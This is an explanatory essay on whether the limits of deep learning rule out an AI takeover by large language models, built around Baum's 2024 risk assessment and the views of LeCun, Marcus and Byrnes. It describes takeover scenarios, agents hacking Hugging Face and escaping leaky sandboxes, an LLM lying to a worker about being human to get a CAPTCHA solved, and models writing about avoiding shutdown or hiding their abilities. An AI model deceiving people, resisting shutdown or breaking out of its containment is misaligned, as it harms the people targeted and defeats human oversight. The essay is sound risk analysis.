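# Do the limits of deep learning mean that large language models will not cause an AI takeover?

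## Large language models, deep learning and the meaning of takeover

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to produce text of its own. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Developers build them by deep learning, which means training many-layered artificial neural networks end to end by making small adjustments that reduce a measured error. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some researchers have warned that LLMs or their descendants could take control of the world from people, with catastrophic results. Others reply that the limits of deep learning will keep LLMs from ever acquiring the abilities needed for a takeover. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024), by Seth Baum, a risk analyst at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, is the fullest treatment of that reply. Baum judged the risk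 to be low, partly because the limits of deep learning seemed fundamental, but acknowledged that LLMs had surprised people before.

### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a calculation made up of many small, similar steps. Each step, or "neuron", takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a "weight", adds up the products and passes on the total, often after a simple operation such as replacing a negative total with zero. The neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights determine what the network computes. A large model has many billions of them, too many to set by hand.

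Training sets the network's weights. The training program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer and calculates a single number, the error, that measures the gap. It then uses calculus to work out, for every weight in every layer, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. The program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error and goes on to the next example. Because the same error is used to adjust all the layers together, nobody has to specify what the middle layers should detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image network whose first layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

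For an LLM, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text "Maria filled the kettle because her guest wanted a cup of", a half-trained network might give "tea" a probability of 20 per cent and "coffee" 15 per cent, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. In the training text, the next word is "tea". The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token, here −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. If a small change to the weights raises the probability of "tea" to 22 per cent, the error falls to about 1.51.

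Training consists of repeating this step an enormous number of times. The correct answer is the next piece of the text itself, so developers need no human labels and can use a large part of what people have written. Predicting the text of a chemistry textbook, a court judgment and a computer program accurately takes more than spelling and grammar, because what comes next often depends on facts or reasoning. One of the main disputes between critics and defenders of deep learning is how much of the facts and reasoning a network learns this way.

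### The transformer

Nearly all LLMs use a network design called the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Recurrent networks, then the standard design, processed a sentence one position at a time. That made training slow, and information about an early word had to persist through many steps to affect a late one. The transformer processes all positions of a training text at once and connects any two of them directly, through an operation called attention.

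Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, a vector, which also encodes the token's position. From each vector the network computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. In symbols,

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

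where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all tokens, d_k is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. (These attention weights change with every text, unlike the trained weights of the network.) In the kettle sentence, the final "of" might draw half of its average from "kettle", a third from "cup" and little from "Maria". Information about the kettle thus reaches the place where the network must predict the drink.

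Vaswani and colleagues ran eight such operations in parallel in each layer and followed them with a small ordinary network. They stacked six layers to process the source sentence and six to produce the translation. Current LLMs are much larger but use the same basic design. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the result.

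Two features of this design often come up in arguments about limits. The first is that the transformer handles many positions in parallel, which made very large training runs practical. The larger model of 2017 trained for three and a half days on eight chips. The first stage of training for a leading model now uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The second feature is that the number of layers is fixed, so the network goes through the same number of successive steps for each token, however hard the question is. A calculation that needs more steps has to be spread over several tokens.

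### From predicting text to carrying out tasks

The first stage of training, pre-training, uses the next-token prediction just described to produce a "base model". A base model continues text, so given a question, it may well add more questions, as an exam paper would, instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the program rewards some outputs, penalises others, and adjusts the weights to make the rewarded kind more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rewards reflect which answers people prefer.

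Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a later addition to training, matters more for the question of limits. The developer gives the model problems in mathematics or programming, and a program called a verifier checks each attempt, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against a set of tests. The model's weights are then adjusted to make successful approaches more likely. Pre-training rewards resemblance to text that people wrote, whereas this method rewards attempts that work, even if no person has ever written anything like them. However, it depends on being able to check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing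 a new direction for research.

This kind of reinforcement learning also trains models to use a chain of thought, which is text that a model writes and draws on before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then gave a strained justification for every line. A reasoning model went through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly settled on the coffee bean. The chain helps because each token goes back into the network as input, so a long chain gives the model many more successive steps than a single pass through its layers. Chains of thought can also be repetitive or lead nowhere, but the same report found that by 2025 improvements were coming increasingly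 from training after the first stage and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier improvements had come largely from bigger models and more data.

In the last step, developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a store of notes, and running it in a loop. The model writes a command, and ordinary software executes it and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The cycle repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. An agent asked to repair a program can read the code, change it, run the tests, see which ones fail and try again.

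A leading system of 2026 is therefore more than a text predictor, although it still emits one token at a time. Many claims about what LLMs cannot do date from before these additions. Baum described the goal of the LLMs of the day as finding the token that best fits their training, cited tests of GPT-4, a 2023 model, as evidence of weak planning, and treated LLMs combined with other software as a separate class of system. A failure in a model that had to answer at once, without tools, may disappear in one that can reason for an hour and run code. But a failure that comes from the network itself, or from the small steps used to adjust it, would persist, because the newer stages use the same kind of network and the same kind of steps. Each claimed limit therefore needs to be checked against the newer systems before it is given much weight.

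How able those systems are depends on the kind of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, rates a task by the time a human expert would need for it. In January 2026, the best model on METR's software tasks succeeded about half the time at tasks of about five hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the best models could finish tasks of about a working week. The task length models can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). By November, AI systems had also solved famous open problems in mathematics. They remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research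 group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

### What counts as a takeover

Baum defines an AI takeover catastrophe by two conditions. First, one or more AI systems take control of the world, so that what happens to humanity depends mainly on how those systems behave, and people can no longer shut them down. The systems might take control by breaking into critical infrastructure, manipulating people over the internet, using robots, or some means that nobody has yet thought of. Second, they use this control in a way that causes a catastrophe, such as human extinction, a large fall in population, a worldwide collapse of living conditions or suffering on a vast scale. Nobody has to intend the catastrophe. For example, AI systems whose goal is to maximise economic production might automate the entire economy and leave most people to starve.

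Most of Baum's analysis concerns the first condition, because how LLMs would use control of the world matters only if they could get it. The argument from limits also concerns this condition, since it is about ability. The definition also leaves out "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence", two common names for milestones in machine ability. Baum avoids both terms and works instead from seven characteristics that a takeover might require. A proof that LLMs will never match people at every mental task would therefore not by itself show that they could never take over.

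Baum describes two ways a takeover could happen. In the first, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom emphasised in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), a single system gains power fast. It improves its own code or seizes large amounts of computing power, defeats the people who try to stop it, suppresses rival AI systems and pursues an objective at odds with human interests. In Baum's version for LLMs, an advanced model tries to get better at identifying tokens and converts the world's resources into a giant factory for that purpose, killing everyone as a side effect. Baum offers this only as an illustration, and notes that some researchers would say LLMs have objectives but not "goals". The example also reflects a period when LLMs mostly predicted text. A more natural worry about an agent that has learned to complete tasks is that it would gather resources and resist interruption in order to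 complete them.

The other scenario is gradual and involves many systems. Baum takes it from essays by two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano (2019) and Andrew Critch (2021). Firms use LLMs to automate more and more of the economy, including the computers that run industry, infrastructure and the armed forces. At first this brings large profits and growth, but eventually people cannot remove the automation without widespread failures and suffering. Oversight then lapses, the systems behave more and more erratically, and people lose access to the resources they need to live. People hand over control a piece at a time, for reasons that look good at each step, so no system has to outwit humanity in an open contest.

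Fast and gradual takeovers require different abilities. Baum suggests that a system's capacity to increase its own intelligence may matter particularly for a fast takeover, because it could let a single system get far ahead of everyone else. A gradual takeover depends more on AI being useful enough, across enough of the economy, for people to come to rely on it. A limit of deep learning that prevented a fast takeover therefore might not prevent a gradual one.

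Takeover differs from misuse, in which people use an AI system for their own harmful ends. Criminals who use an LLM to run scams or write malicious software still decide what it is for. Misuse could kill millions, for example if terrorists designed a pathogen with an LLM's help, but it would not be a takeover if no AI system controlled anything. Somebody could also deliberately build a system to seize the world and wreck it. Under Baum's definition, this would be a takeover because the machine would end up in control. Baum thinks such a design is unlikely, since people generally do not want catastrophes.

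LLMs also cause everyday harm. Baum mentions misinformation, biased text, a large environmental footprint and the use of low-paid workers to keep harmful content out of the models' answers. These harms don't require the abilities that a takeover would, so the limits of deep learning do little to prevent them. Some limits even cause harm, as when a model invents a fact and a user relies on it. "Loss of control", a term in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is broader than takeover. It refers to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. An agent that kept copying itself between servers faster than people could delete it would qualify, even if it controlled very little. The hardest distinction is between the gradual scenario and ordinary automation, because the two would look the same for years. On Baum's definition, the difference is whether people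 could still take back what they had handed over.

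## The argument and its premises

To estimate how likely LLMs are to take over the world, Baum compared the characteristics an AI system might need for a takeover with those LLMs had shown by mid-2024. The gap was wide, and the argument from limits is a reason to expect it to stay wide.

### Seven characteristics and a formula

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* proposed the first six characteristics as what a single system would need for a fast takeover. Baum added the seventh, dangerous goals, to cover whether a system able to take over would do so with catastrophic results.

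| Characteristic | What it means |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | The system increases its own mental abilities, for example by getting more computing power, copying itself or rewriting its code. |
| Strategizing | It plans towards distant goals, even in a complex setting with intelligent opponents. |
| Social manipulation | It gets people and institutions to help it, knowingly or not, through persuasion, trade, deception, distraction or coercion. |
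| Hacking | It finds and exploits security flaws in computer systems, despite human opposition. |
| Technology research | It leads the development of new technologies, such as weapons or surveillance, that give it power over people. |
| Economic productivity | It earns money or does useful work that improves its position relative to people. |
| Dangerous goals | It pursues goals that would bring about a takeover catastrophe if it achieved them. |

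Baum warns that these characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient. No AI system has ever taken over the world, so there is no case to learn from. Baum also deliberately kept the descriptions short, because more detail could help somebody build a dangerous system.

The abilities that other writers list are all included in this list. Critch's account of gradual takeover starts with people using systems that are good at planning and language to build a more productive economy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith stressed planning and strategic awareness in 2022 and the deception of human supervisors in 2023. Strategizing and social manipulation figure in all these accounts. Baum considers strategizing arguably the most important ability, because it is hard to imagine a takeover by a system that is bad at it.

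A deliberately simple formula ties the characteristics together:

$$R = P_T(C_1,\ldots,C_6)\times P_K(C_7)$$

Here R is the risk of takeover catastrophe from a particular system, and C₁ to C₇ are the seven characteristics in order. P_T, the probability that the system is able to take over, depends on the first six characteristics and perhaps on others that nobody has identified. P_K, the probability that a catastrophe follows if the system has that ability, depends on the system's goals. (One sentence in Baum's article links the goals to P_T, which is evidently a slip.) As an invented example, a 2 per cent chance that the system is able to take over and a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is able would give a risk of 1 per cent.

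Baum gives no numbers, mainly because nobody knows the form of P_T. One ability can strengthen another. For example, a system that manipulates people can trick an employee into revealing a password, and one that earns money can buy computing power. The evidence about LLMs is also incomplete, since developers keep some details secret and do not fully understand how their own models work.

The argument from limits depends a good deal on the form of P_T, which is unknown. If strategizing is essential, a system that can't strategize has a P_T of zero, however well it hacks or persuades. But if a system could make up for poor planning, say by paying people to plan for it, P_T would stay above zero.

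The other factor, P_K, is less reassuring. Even predicting tokens seems to be a dangerous goal, as Baum's scenario of the giant factory illustrates. Baum also considers the more hopeful possibility that LLMs only recognise statistical patterns and have no understanding of the world, in which case the idea of seizing resources might never arise. However, a system that knew so little of the world could probably not take it over either, and one that knew enough to succeed might well have dangerous goals. Any reassurance from the limits of deep learning therefore has to come mostly through P_T.

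### Baum's findings on the LLMs of 2023 and 2024

Baum's evidence about LLMs is dated because it concerns GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Their most prominent weakness was strategizing. In one test, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues asked GPT-4 for sentences that still make sense with the words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does. Even with the hint to use a noun, a verb and a noun, GPT-4 offered "We need both to survive", which reverses to "Survive to both need we". The task requires planning because the first word must also work as the last word of the reversed sentence, and the model has to choose it before writing the rest. The task is much easier for a model that can draft a sentence, reverse it and try again, so the failure is better evidence about GPT-4 answering immediately than about deep learning.

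LLMs also showed hints of a more worrying kind of strategy. Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that LLMs produced text about avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources, which are useful steps towards almost any goal. Baum was cautious about this finding, since a model might write such text merely because it resembles its training data.

In work on intelligence amplification, one team had an LLM answer existing sets of questions, including word problems, and then trained it on its own answers. Another team used LLMs to write a million programming problems with solutions, and training on these improved the models' coding. Both methods worked, but only in narrow areas. Heavy industrial investment drove progress at the leading edge. Baum wrote that it would be much more alarming if LLMs did most of the leading research on LLMs.

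In hacking and technology research, LLMs could help a person test a network for weaknesses or design a molecule, but people were still in charge. Takeover would require a system to carry out such projects by itself and for its own ends. LLMs' scientific output was also unreliable. Meta withdrew Galactica, an LLM for science, after three days because it made up scientific claims.

LLMs did better at social manipulation. One reportedly got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by claiming to be a person with impaired vision. More advanced models also did better as the killer in a game in which one player secretly kills the others. But LLMs sometimes missed the point in ways that would hamper a manipulator. When the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked ChatGPT for managerial advice on creating a new universe, it gave tips suited to a small business. LLMs also showed promise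 in raising economic productivity, with the largest gains among less skilled workers, although the companies that sold them were losing money.

Baum concluded that the probability that these models were capable of takeover was low, "perhaps very low". It was not zero because testers might have missed some abilities, theorists might be wrong about what a takeover requires, and a model might be hiding what it can do.

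Baum was less sure about future LLMs. The article includes a hand-drawn curve on which risk rises as models grow and then levels off. If LLMs still cannot take over when the curve levels off, they never will, but nobody knows where that point is. Baum thought the continuing risk was low, partly because of "seemingly fundamental limitations of the deep learning paradigm". Against this, Baum noted that LLMs had already produced surprises, that it is difficult to see inside them, and that supporters of the scaling hypothesis, who expect larger systems to reach very advanced abilities, could be right. Baum concluded that the risk from future LLMs is above zero, but that nobody can readily quantify it.

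Baum recommended that governments watch for growth in the seven characteristics and be ready to halt research if warning signs appear. He objected to a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who prominently argues that advanced AI will kill everyone, for a worldwide moratorium backed by military force, including air strikes on rogue data centres. Baum argued that this could raise the risk of nuclear war and that current LLMs did not seem close enough to takeover to justify it.

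### The premises

Baum treats the limits of deep learning as one consideration among several. Stated as a strict argument, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. To take over the world, an AI system needs certain abilities.
2. Deep learning cannot supply at least one of those abilities, at any scale.
3. Future LLMs will still be deep learning systems.
4. Therefore, LLMs will not be capable of takeover.

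If the first three statements are true, so is the fourth. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Premise 1 is plausible only for abilities that a takeover requires, and Baum does not guarantee that the seven characteristics are required. It also matters how much of an ability is enough. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, the AI safety researcher Byrnes (2023) holds that LLMs will always be bad at some important things. In a comment under the post, however, Byrnes admitted to new uncertainty about whether they might be "still powerful enough to launch a successful coup against humanity", though Byrnes still expected that they would not be. The worry is fair, because an LLM could be worse than the best possible AI and still be good enough to beat people.

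The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Critics have proposed several abilities that deep learning might lack, including logical reasoning, coping with unfamiliar situations, planning, and learning from experience after training. The argument works only if takeover requires the ability that deep learning lacks. For example, a proof that transformers make mistakes when multiplying long numbers in a single pass would matter only if a system needed to do that to strategize and could not use a calculator instead.

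Premise 3 is close to a matter of definition, since it is automatically true if an LLM is defined as a deep learning system. Under that definition, if a company added a new way of learning that supplied the missing ability, its product would no longer be simply an LLM. Statement 4 would then not apply to the product, even if the company still sold it under the same name.

Statement 4 does not settle what governments should do, either. To get from there to the claim that strong measures against AI takeover are not yet warranted, a further premise is necessary:

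5. Nothing else will soon supply what LLMs lack.

Byrnes complains that people often skip this step. One of his examples is an essay by the writer Venkatesh Rao, who argues that a model trained on internet text will not become a powerful agent, though an AI trained with a robot body could. Rao treats this as a reason to dismiss the fear of AI catastrophe. Byrnes replies that if powerful agents require robot bodies, people will obviously build AI with robot bodies sooner or later, so they should discuss the dangers of that kind of AI.

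Baum does not assert premise 5. Most of the article is about LLMs, and Baum considers the risk more significant for systems that combine them with other kinds of AI. Monitoring can partly replace the missing premise. If a successor to LLMs gave clear signs of danger well in advance, governments could wait for those signs before acting. The case for waiting therefore requires confidence either that no successor is near or that one would give enough warning.

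### Never, not soon and not alone

People who cite the limits of LLMs make claims of different strength. Some say that LLMs can never acquire the abilities needed for a takeover, and others say only that they will not do so soon. Still others say that LLMs cannot take over alone, which leaves open that they could do so as part of a larger system.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on deep learning, was chief AI scientist at Meta before founding AMI Labs. He is the best-known proponent of the view that LLMs will never lead to human-level AI. TechSpot reported that he made this argument to the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024, saying that LLMs lack lasting memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. He said they show that "you can manipulate language and not be smart". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes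 him arguing in July 2026 that small children learn more about the world just by looking at it than even the largest chatbot can learn from everything written on the internet. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports him saying in October that LLMs do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions.

LeCun's "never" is about LLMs, not deep learning as a whole. The "world models" that AMI Labs is building to predict what will happen in the physical world are also neural networks. He therefore rejects premise 2 as worded above and would replace "deep learning" with "training on text". That makes premise 5 harder for him to defend, because he has reportedly raised a billion dollars to supply what LLMs lack.

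Even so, on the same visit to Seoul, LeCun called AI takeover science fiction and opposed proposals to slow development, arguing that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said that outside mathematics and software development, current AI merely reproduces knowledge that people have built up. Those exceptions are large, because software skill is most of what hacking requires and much of what a system would need to improve its own code.

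He also gave two reasons unrelated to the limits of deep learning. The first is that developers can adjust LLMs so that they do not give dangerous answers. The second is that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. That counts against a fast takeover but does little to rule out a gradual one.

LeCun's response to that year's security incidents also has little to do with limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun said the agents did what people had asked of them and that the "sandboxes", the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". If he is right, better engineering would prevent such incidents. But his argument is about control, and he grants that the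 agents were able to break into a real company.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, makes the more modest claim that AI will not take over soon. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he says he does not believe that machines are trying to take over the world, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". He adds that they are not superintelligent yet but presumably will be eventually. Because his claim is limited to the near term, new evidence about the pace of progress could strengthen or weaken it.

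The user Fods12 (2023) made a detailed early case for "not soon" on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement many of whose members work on AI risk. *Intrinsic limitations of GPT-4 and other large language models* argued that LLMs have limits "which cannot be overcome within the existing development paradigm". Rationale Magazine (2023) published a nearly identical text that May.

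Fods12 first argues that LLMs store associations between words and lack the structured, flexible ideas of meaning that people have. On this view, invented facts are a lasting problem, because the same process produces true and false sentences and nothing in the model distinguishes them. A second limit concerns compositionality, the ability to combine familiar elements in new ways by following abstract rules. Someone who learns that "to blick" means to tap twice can immediately understand "blick slowly, then blick again". Fods12 expected transformers to keep struggling with this because they do not learn explicit symbols and rules.

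Fods12 also doubted that adding tools would help much. Auto-GPT, an early attempt to turn GPT into an agent, often got stuck in loops and could not apply what it had learned to similar problems. Fods12 thought a general-purpose system would need many carefully connected parts, only one of them an LLM, and would probably take decades of research. Businesses would also take decades to adapt, as they had with cars, computers and the internet. LLMs might exceed people across a wide range of tasks in 30 or 50 years, but "almost certainly not within the next five or ten years", and not through LLM development alone. Fods12 therefore argued that the movement should stop concentrating on LLMs and short timescales, and put significant resources into work with longer-term benefits.

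The essay's claims about agents have held up worst in the three and a half years since. Agents built around LLMs can now finish software tasks that take a skilled person about a week, and getting there did not take decades of waiting for a new architecture. Fods12 also took the extensive further work on GPT-4 after its initial training as a sign that the transformer was inadequate. That argument was weak from the start, because further training can also be an ordinary way of improving a sound design, and it has since become a main source of progress. The claims about false statements and compositionality are harder to dismiss, because they concern what a network learns rather than the engineering around it.

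A reader asked in the comments whether it would be worse to be wrong after preparing for short timescales or after preparing for long ones. Fods12's advice depends on the answer as well as on the forecast. Early work on LLMs may waste some effort if dangerous systems arrive late, but work planned for later decades will come too late if they arrive early.

The claim that LLMs cannot take over alone is the weakest of the three and the easiest to defend. Baum points to an AI system that played Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, by combining a language model with separate planning and learning algorithms. The LLM handled the conversation, and the other algorithms made up for its poor strategy. Baum suggests that such combinations may be the most viable route to a takeover involving LLMs. On this view, a limit of LLMs is reassuring only until someone builds a component that makes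 up for it, and developers have commercial reasons to try.

### Accepting the limits and still worrying

Some researchers agree that LLMs are limited but do not find this reassuring. Byrnes answers "No no no, a million times no" when asked whether the limits would show that worry about AI catastrophe is mistaken. The case for that worry is older than LLMs, and many versions of it do not mention them. Byrnes would even be slightly less concerned if scaled-up LLMs were enough to transform the world. He also thinks 10 or 20 years is plenty of time for people to invent and refine a different method.

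In a June 2026 update, Byrnes regretted saying that LLMs would "plateau". He compared them to chess engines, which improve with every version and still pose no threat of takeover. LLMs might also keep getting better at some things while always remaining bad at others. The comparison is sound, but it makes the claim harder to test. Success at more tasks cannot refute it unless someone states in advance which tasks LLMs will keep failing. Byrnes mostly declines to do so because he fears the explanation would help others build dangerous AI sooner.

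Byrnes's policy advice also differs from Baum's. If the dangerous systems will not be LLMs, a pause on training giant models would probably do harm, because researchers would put more effort into finding better algorithms. Byrnes would rather persuade researchers to stop publishing the ideas that could lead to dangerous systems.

Marcus worries that the limits themselves could make LLMs dangerous. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023), he called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the road to general intelligence, but warned that mediocre AI could do great damage if it was unreliable and had wide access to the world. He argued that a person of modest intelligence who held the nuclear codes could destroy the world, so "the critical variable is not intelligence but power". At a December event reported in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he said of LLMs that "you can't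 really align them", meaning that developers cannot make them reliably follow human intentions and values.

By September 2026, Marcus was calling for a boycott of generative AI and for a pause in building, or at least deploying, AI that nobody can trust (*The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, 2026). "My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high", Marcus wrote, where p(doom) is the probability that AI wipes out humanity. The low figure rests partly on the limits of LLMs, but Marcus also argues that people are spread across the world, varied and resilient, and would fight back, so a machine attack might cause casualties but would not kill everyone. Marcus expects catastrophe to come instead from AI-generated pathogens, from wars that disinformation starts or escalates, or from attacks on critical infrastructure. Most of these would be misuse or accidents rather than takeovers in Baum's sense.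 Still, unreliability matters to Baum's formula. A system that often misjudges situations may be worse at seizing control, which lowers P_T, but if it did gain control it might also be less likely to respect human wishes, which raises P_K.

*The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) also says that some failures of LLMs may come from their design and not just their size, but that there is broad agreement that they could cause serious harm, either because they are not sophisticated enough or because they are sophisticated and hard to control. In NYU's *AGI's ETA*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius calls general intelligence a convenient fiction. He is less worried about superintelligent machines taking over than about a society that leaves so much of its thinking to AI that little room remains for human excellence. His fear differs from Baum's, although in the gradual scenario a takeover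 also begins with people who have come to depend on machines.

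## What makes a limitation fundamental, and where the paradigm ends

Premise 2 of the argument from limits is that deep learning cannot supply some ability that a takeover requires. "Cannot" covers several situations. An LLM may fail at a task because no network of its kind could do it, because training never finds the right weights, because success would cost too much, or because nobody has yet built a product that does it. A limitation is fundamental only if more data, more computing power and ordinary engineering within deep learning would all fail to remove it.

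### Four kinds of limit

| Kind of limit | What it means | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressivity | No setting of the weights would make the network do the task. | A mathematical proof that covers every setting | One network of that design that does the task |
| Learnability | Some setting works, but training does not find it. | A working setting, plus a proof or broad evidence that training misses it | A training method that finds it |
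| Resources | Training would find a working setting only at an impossible cost. | A sound estimate of how the cost grows | A much cheaper method |
| Current gap | Present products lack the ability. | Fair tests of present products | A better product |

Parity, the task of telling whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s, is a clean example of an expressivity limit. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that no single-layer transformer solves it for strings of every length, whatever its weights. But two layers are enough, and adding a layer is ordinary engineering. So even a proven expressivity limit is fundamental only if it holds for every design that developers could reasonably use.

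Kozachinskiy and colleagues also mention a simple case where resources are the obstacle. A large enough network can compute any yes-or-no function of a string of bits, but in the obvious construction the network's size grows exponentially with the string's length. If it doubled with every bit, a network for 300 bits would need more parts than there are atoms in the observable universe. For many functions, a better construction gives a far smaller network, so an estimate based on the best known method may still be too high.

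Multiplication is an example of a learnability limit. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and give the answer directly. With standard training, a two-layer network got less than 1 per cent of the answers right, and a twelve-layer network did no better. The researchers then trained the two-layer design on examples that included the working, and removed a little more of the working at each stage until only the question and answer were left. The network then scored 100 per cent, which shows that suitable weights existed but standard training had not found them.

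Under standard training, the network quickly learned the digits at either end of the answer but got stuck on the middle ones, which depend on many separate products and on what is carried over. No small adjustment got it past this point. Bai and colleagues solved the problem another way, by training the network to predict the running sum as a second target. It then learned to multiply without ever being shown the intermediate steps. The better training signal worked where a bigger network had not helped, and changing the training signal is well within deep learning.

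A failed test is not enough to establish even a current gap in ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish competence, or what a system can do under ideal conditions, from its performance on a particular occasion. In one comparison, people beat LLMs at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

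Computing time can matter just as much. One experimental network could refine its internal state a variable number of times before answering. It was given a sentence about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big, and it had to fill in what was too big. After a few rounds the network favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

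### Sorting five complaints

Hallucination, the invention of false statements, covers several problems. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame its persistence largely on incentives. Most tests give credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting uncertainty, so developers produce models that guess. If that is right, scoring tests differently would reduce hallucination, which makes it partly a current gap. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) deals with a mathematical obstacle. A system can avoid hallucinating by never answering, so the question is how wide a range of questions it can answer without ever being wrong. The obstacle comes from the theory of what can be computed, so it applies to every computer program, not just to deep learning.

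Multiplying long numbers is a learnability limit for a network that has had standard training and must answer immediately, but the limit does not apply to a model with a calculator.

Loss of memory between sessions is, in its simple form, a current gap. A model's weights do not change while people use it, so by default it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Developers can close much of the gap by saving notes and adding the relevant ones to the model's input, but notes work better for facts than for skills. It is harder to say whether deep learning can build lasting skills into the weights during use, and at what cost.

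Researchers dispute whether LLMs are weak at reasoning by analogy. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, LLMs matched or beat the average person at completing patterns of letters, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that LLMs lack a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that LLMs did worse because the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which they do badly without a tool for running programs.

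The complaint that deep learning needs too many examples is about resources. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, reports that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, trained on 196 million games. At two hours a game, these would take about 44,750 years. That much practice was feasible because a computer can play Go quickly and cheaply. It would be impractical for a skill such as running a company, where each attempt takes years and nobody has a good simulation.

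### From "does not" to "never"

Sublime's article also goes from a true statement about present networks to a claim about what is possible. Sublime points out that a network's input and output layers have a fixed form, and that changing them basically means training again from scratch. Sublime therefore calls it "absolutely impossible" for AI systems to escape as they do in fiction, by connecting to systems they were never supposed to reach. But an LLM can do very different things with the same output layer. For example, an agent's tokens can spell out a command to log in to another computer. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not need new output layers.

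In *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, a blog post from the GPT-4 period, Saba goes further and calls the bias of LLMs and their inability to judge truth "paradigmatic", meaning that they result from how deep networks are built and trained, and that scale will not fix them. Saba then argues that deliberate harm requires carrying out a plan. Before each new step, a system must know that the last one succeeded, so it must be able to tell what is now true. Saba concludes that because LLMs cannot do this, "entities like LLMs can never be harmful".

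The argument fails at the step about truth. A system that judges truth poorly in general may still be able to check whether a particular action worked. A coding agent does this whenever it runs tests and reads the results, and a plan needs only enough local checks like these.

Saba adds that an LLM "only computes multiplication and weighted addition". This is a fair rough description, but it is just as true when the LLM succeeds, so it cannot explain why the LLM fails. To prove that a current gap is an expressivity limit, a critic would have to specify the missing ability precisely and show that no setting of the weights could supply it, in any design the field might use. Baum is more careful and calls the limitations only "seemingly" fundamental. But the tests of 2023 models that he cites can establish current gaps at most, and for the claim that the limitations are fundamental he relies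 on the arguments of experts who disagree with one another.

### Where deep learning ends

The definition of deep learning as the end-to-end training of many-layered networks fits a bare LLM well, but it fits commercial AI systems less well because large parts of them are ordinary software that nobody trained.

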